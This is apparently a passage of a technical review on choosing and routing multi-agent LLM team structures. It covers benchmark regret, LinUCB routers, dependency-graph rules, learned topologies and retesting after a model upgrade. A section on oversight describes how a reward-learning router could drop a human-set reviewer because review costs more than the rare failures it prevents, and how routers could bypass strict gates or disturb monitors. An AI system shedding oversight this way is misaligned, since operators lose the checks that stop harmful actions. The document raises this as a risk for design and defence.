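| ClaweBench, three models | Qin-Han | 43.4 | 43.6 | 0.2 |

The Kimi runs account for 92% of the regret on PinchBench, because the Edo team scored 55 points less than the Mongol team with Kimi. A software fault may have spoiled those runs.

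This loss affects engineers who pick a structure using one model and keep it after switching to another, so it is a reason to retest after an upgrade. An engineer who only ever uses one model can avoid the loss by picking the best structure for that model.

Choosing an institution for each kind of task gains less. If an engineer uses one model equally often on both benchmarks, choosing the best institution for each benchmark instead of the best single one for both raises the score by about 2 points with Kimi, 2.5 with MiniMax and just over 4 with Gemini.

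Even that gain depends on the engineer recognising the kind of task before starting. In the earlier invented crossover, with equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, perfect sorting scores 7.5 points higher than always using the gated chain. If the sorter mislabels 20% of the tasks of each kind, the gain falls to 3.5 points, and if it mislabels more than 37.5%, sorting scores lower than always using the gated chain.

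### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose seven structures all complete 60% of tasks on average, and the score from a single run has a standard deviation of 10 points. If each structure is run once, the highest of the seven scores will average about 73.5%. An engineer who picks that structure and reports that score will overstate its performance, because its expected score on the next run is still 60%.

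This luck also inflates regret. If the engineer picks the best of these seven structures for each of three models, the winners again average 73.5%. A fixed structure's score is an average over three runs, so luck affects it less, and the best fixed structure averages about 67.8%. The measured regret is therefore nearly 6 points, even though the choice of structure makes no difference.

With 23 independent PinchBench tasks, the standard deviation of a score due to chance is at most about ten points, so chance explains at most a modest part of the 20-point regret. On ClaweBench, a standard deviation of 1.2 points would produce a regret of about 0.7 points even if the structures were equally good, which is more than the 0.2 in the table.

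A second run corrects the problem. The engineer uses the first run to choose the best fixed structure and the best structure for each model, then compares the two policies on the second run only. If all seven structures were equally good, both policies would average 60% and the regret would average zero. The engineer can use all the data by swapping the two runs and repeating the calculation. Using new tasks for the second run, as in the two-stage design, is better still.

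### A router that learns from its results

Chen and colleagues built a router into IMACS, the framework they also used for their accountability experiments. The router chooses among six methods of combining agents' work. The cost penalty in the table reflects how many model calls a method makes, and the last column comes from a simulation of 400 tasks.

| Method | How the agents produce an answer | Cost penalty | Average reward if always used |
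|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | The most common answer wins | 0.10 | 0.629 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | A coordinator combines several answers | 0.15 | 0.669 |
| Blender | The team ranks its answers and one agent merges the best | 0.15 | 0.652 |
| Reflexion | An agent criticises its own attempt and tries again | 0.20 | 0.621 |
| Plan-and-execute | The team divides the task into steps and carries them out | 0.25 | 0.550 |
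| Debate | Agents criticise one another and revise | 0.30 | 0.519 |

For each task, the router does the following:

1. It turns the text of the task into seven numbers from 0 to 1. One is always 1. The others measure the length, the number of questions, signs of subtasks, words that suggest reasoning, words that suggest a factual question, and whether the task contains code.
2. For each method, it predicts a reward from these numbers and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It picks the method with the highest total.
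3. The team does the task, and an evaluator gives the result a quality score from 0 to 1. The reward is this score minus the cost penalty.
4. The router updates its prediction for the method it used.

The rule for the second step is called LinUCB. If x is the list of seven numbers, a method's total is

θ · x + 0.6 √(xᵀA⁻¹x), where θ = A⁻¹b

The matrix A records which kinds of task the method has handled, and the vector b records the rewards it received on them. A starts as the identity matrix and b as all zeros. After a reward r, the router adds xxᵀ to A and rx to b.

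Suppose a factual question has x = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Before any results, every method has a predicted reward of 0 and a bonus of 0.6 × √2 = 0.85, so the methods tie. Suppose the router picks voting, which gets a quality score of 0.9 and therefore a reward of 0.8. The two non-zero entries of θ become 0.27. For the next question with the same x, voting has a predicted reward of 0.53 and a smaller bonus of 0.49, for a total of 1.02. The other methods stay at 0.85, so the router picks voting again. If the reward had been only 0.3, voting's total would have dropped to 0.69 and the router would have picked another method.

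The router can be slow to explore. If voting kept earning 0.8 on identical questions, the router would use it more than 130 times before trying another method, even if one of the others would have earned slightly more.

In the simulation, the router's average reward was 0.708, compared with 0.669 for the best fixed method and 0.754 for a perfect chooser, so it captured a little under half of the possible gain. But Chen and colleagues designed the simulation so that each kind of task had a different best method, so it can't show that this is true of real tasks. The simulated quality scores also had a standard deviation of only 0.03, compared with 0.46 for a real pass-or-fail task with a 70% success rate. Measuring a method's average equally precisely with pass-or-fail results would take over 200 times as many tasks.

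IMACS took its assumptions about which method suits which task from earlier papers, and they did not hold up well in a small test. It recommends voting for mathematics, but voting solved six of ten arithmetic problems, while debate and plan-and-execute each solved nine. No method clearly beat the strongest single model on any of the five benchmarks, yet the router can't choose a single agent.

With real models, the router ran for only 18 rounds on one set of tasks and 20 on another, and on each set it mostly used one method that needs little compute. Chen and colleagues present these runs as a check that the software works. They didn't run a fixed method on the same tasks with equal compute, or try a trained router on an unseen model. That would be risky, because the seven numbers describe only the task, and rewards earned with the old model would still influence the router's choices.

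### Choosing from the task's dependency graph

Yu (2026), in *AdaptOrch*, chooses a structure before any agent starts work. A language model breaks the task into subtasks, lists which ones depend on others, and rates each dependency from 0 (none) to 1 (critical). A fixed rule then chooses:

- If no subtask depends on another, they all run in parallel.
- If no two subtasks can run at the same time, they form a chain.
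- If the average dependency is above 0.6 and there are more than five subtasks, a lead agent coordinates the work.
- If the average is 0.6 or lower and more than half of the subtasks can run at once, they all run in parallel.
- Otherwise, the subtasks run in stages, with parallel work inside each stage. Yu calls this the hybrid structure.

The rule would choose a chain for the diorite wall in Kim and colleagues' Minecraft benchmark. Their finance task has three investigations and a summary that needs all three reports. The rule would count these as strong dependencies, rated 0.7, and run the investigations in parallel before the summary. But if the model rated them as weak, at 0.3, the rule would run all four subtasks at once, and the summary would start without the reports it needs. The choice therefore relies heavily on the model's ratings.

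Yu tested the rule on software bugs, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and linked questions.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond | HotpotQA | Tokens per SWE-bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one attempt | 42.8 | 46.2 | 68.3 | 12,300 |
| Always parallel | 47.3 | 44.1 | 72.8 | 52,100 |
| Always a chain | 45.6 | 50.3 | 69.1 | 48,900 |
| One model, many samples and a vote | 51.5 | 52.3 | 75.5 | 43,200 |
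| AdaptOrch | 52.6 | 53.1 | 76.4 | 41,800 |

The abstract reports improvements of 12% to 23% over fixed structures, but those percentages come from comparing AdaptOrch with a single attempt by one model. AdaptOrch leads by only 0.8 to 1.1 points over one model that samples many answers with about the same number of tokens. With 425 SWE-bench tasks, a lead that small could easily be chance. Using the hybrid structure for every SWE-bench task scored 49.8%, 2.8 points less than AdaptOrch, though Yu doesn't report how many tokens this used.

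Yu set the rule's threshold on 15% of the tasks and tested it on the rest, which is good practice. But Yu used the same five models throughout, all now well out of date, and so didn't test the rule on an unseen model. The tables also give inconsistent figures for how often the rule chose the hybrid structure. In one, that structure handles at least 16% of the tasks on every benchmark, while in another it handles less than 15% of all tasks.

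Yu also proves that structure matters more than the choice of model once models are nearly equal. The proof assumes that structure changes quality by some minimum amount, so it can't show that structure matters in practice.

### Learned structures and unfamiliar models

Some researchers train software to design the links between agents. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains*, May 2026) trained a small network on structures that an existing optimiser had produced for many exam questions. For a new question, the network generates a starting structure, which another optimiser refines. They penalised the network during training for encoding which subject a structure came from, so that what it learned might carry over to other subjects.

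With Llama 3 8B, this raised one optimiser's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, from 65.6% to 68.5%, and cut its tokens per question from about 800 to 478. It also helped on subjects outside the training data, for example raising the astronomy score from 71.4% to 73.5%.

Zhang and colleagues used three models but never trained the network with one and tested it with another. They compared it with other adaptive methods and single agents, but not with a strong fixed structure that used equal compute. Producing the training structures also took about 120 million tokens, and the network has to answer about 373,000 questions to save that many. If a model upgrade required new training structures before then, the savings would never make up for the tokens used.

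*CARD* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a model upgrade. Its software reads a description of each agent's model and tools, then designs the links between agents. The researchers trained it with GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, then used it with GPT-4o and Qwen 72B without retraining. On those two models, it beat a fixed debate by an average of 5.3 points over three benchmarks. It beat AFlow, an automatic designer that gets no such description, by only 1 point, which is one or two tasks per benchmark. This is decent evidence that a design can carry over to a new model, but because the comparison didn't hold token use equal, it doesn't show that the design beats a well-chosen fixed structure.

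*ResMAS* (2026) reused its generated structures with two other models and beat rival optimisers, although it tuned the prompts again for each model. Other learned choices carry over less well. In *HieraMAS* (2026), a router called MasRouter did much worse on unfamiliar exam subjects, apparently because it kept picking models that were weak in those subjects.

The best evidence for just trying a few fixed structures comes from *Codebook Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026). In seven settings, the best of a chain, a star and a fully connected team came within 1.4 points of every structure its software generated. The best of the three varied by setting, with gaps of up to 4.3 points, and on mathematics the chain used 2.9 times as many tokens as the fully connected team. Each setting had one run, usually of 200 tasks, and the best fixed structure was identified only from the results, so luck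 probably raised its score a little. The paper also reports that successful structures reduce to about six designs, but its training data contained only six.

### Audit, cost and oversight

A fixed structure is easier to audit, because every task goes through the same stages and the same agent signs off. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) recommends a design record that names the property a design should secure, the assumptions behind it and the control point responsible. A fixed structure needs one such record, while a router that chooses among six structures needs one for each structure and another for itself. After a failure, engineers also have to find out why the router chose the structure that failed.

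A fixed structure also makes resource use somewhat easier to predict. On PinchBench, Edo took 3.0 steps per task with every model, while Tang's steps varied almost fivefold. But Edo's token use still ranged from 6,000 per task with Kimi to 216,000 with Gemini, so an engineer has to measure even a fixed structure's token use again with each model.

Switching can also disrupt monitoring. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a baseline from approved runs. A new model version makes that baseline meaningless, so the framework suspends the agent until it passes validation again. Changing the team's structure probably causes a similar problem, because a normal debate run looks very different from a normal chain run.

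Switching structures between tasks is easiest to justify when one structure has a large, repeatable lead on a recognisable kind of task, as coordinators did on finance questions in Kim and colleagues' study. An engineer can write a rule for that in one sentence, and an auditor can check it. For most teams, such a rule is probably better than a router that keeps learning.

A learning router may also improve its score by removing oversight, which is dangerous. Suppose adding a reviewer lowers the reward for each task by 0.1 because of the extra model calls. If the reviewer prevents one serious failure in every 500 tasks, and each failure would have cut the quality score from 1 to 0, the reviewer adds only 0.002 to the average reward. The router would learn to avoid the reviewer, even if the failure was the deletion of a customer's database.

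*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* proposes a "meta-governance" layer that would choose structures while the agents work, using signals such as how often gates approve proposals. A low approval rate may mean that a reviewer is too strict or that it is correctly stopping bad work. A layer that avoids gates with low approval rates would do the most damage in the second case.

An engineer can limit this risk by deciding separately which actions need review, and letting the router choose only among structures that include that review. Agents should also have the same permissions in every structure. Harm needs a fixed limit, because if it is just one term in the router's score, the router can choose a more harmful structure that performs better on the task.

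### Retesting after a model upgrade

A better model doesn't always improve a system built around an older one. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a benchmark on which a newer model modestly improved a general agent but made several specialised agents worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer model versions failed on some items that older ones had handled, especially with a rigid multi-step prompt. In *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models for Rapid, Multi-scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers tried eight substitutes for the model that ran their analysis, and four never produced a usable report.

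The software that serves a model can also affect how the model behaves. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) reports that the same Llama model ignored tool results behind one gateway but not another. A change of gateway or provider is therefore also a reason to retest.

The procedure below is for one kind of pass-or-fail task, and uses the noise assumed in the earlier design.

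1. **Record the setup.** Write down the exact model version, prompts, harness, gateway and grader. Keep the old model available as a fallback, and use the same grader for every version.
2. **Write the rule in advance.** Set the smallest lead that would repay the cost of switching, the highest acceptable cost per task and a limit on harmful actions.
3. **Look for faults.** Repeat the earlier harness checks with the new model, using about ten tasks per structure, and fix any faults before scoring.
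4. **Run a paired pilot.** Use the same 200 tasks for five versions: the current structure with the old model, and then, with the new model, the current structure, a placebo variant of it, one challenger and a single agent. Alternate between the versions and spread the runs over two days.
5. **Check the placebo.** Its score should be within 8 points of the original's 95% of the time. If the gap is larger, look for an outage or another fault and repeat the pilot.
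6. **Decide on the model.** Compare the old and new models in the current structure. Losses on single tasks need care, because two runs of an identical system would typically have about 33 tasks out of 200 that the first passes and the second fails. If the new model is reliably worse or breaks a limit, keep the old one.
7. **Decide on the structure.** Keep the current structure unless the challenger or the single agent leads it by at least 5 points. If one does, run it and the current structure on 400 new tasks. Switch only if the 95% interval for the new lead is entirely above zero, the lead is at least the minimum set in advance, and the cost and harm limits hold.

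The pilot takes 1,000 attempts and the confirmation takes 800. Together they cost about $220 at the token use and price assumed for the earlier design. If the minimum lead is no more than 6 points, a challenger that is really 10 points better has about an 80% chance of replacing the current structure, and one that is no better has well under a 1% chance. A challenger that is 5 points better will usually fail, so an engineer who cares about gains of that size needs more tasks.

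*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging the model's identifier with every decision and replaying a set of recorded cases at each update. Replaying a small set every month would also help catch changes a provider makes without changing the identifier.
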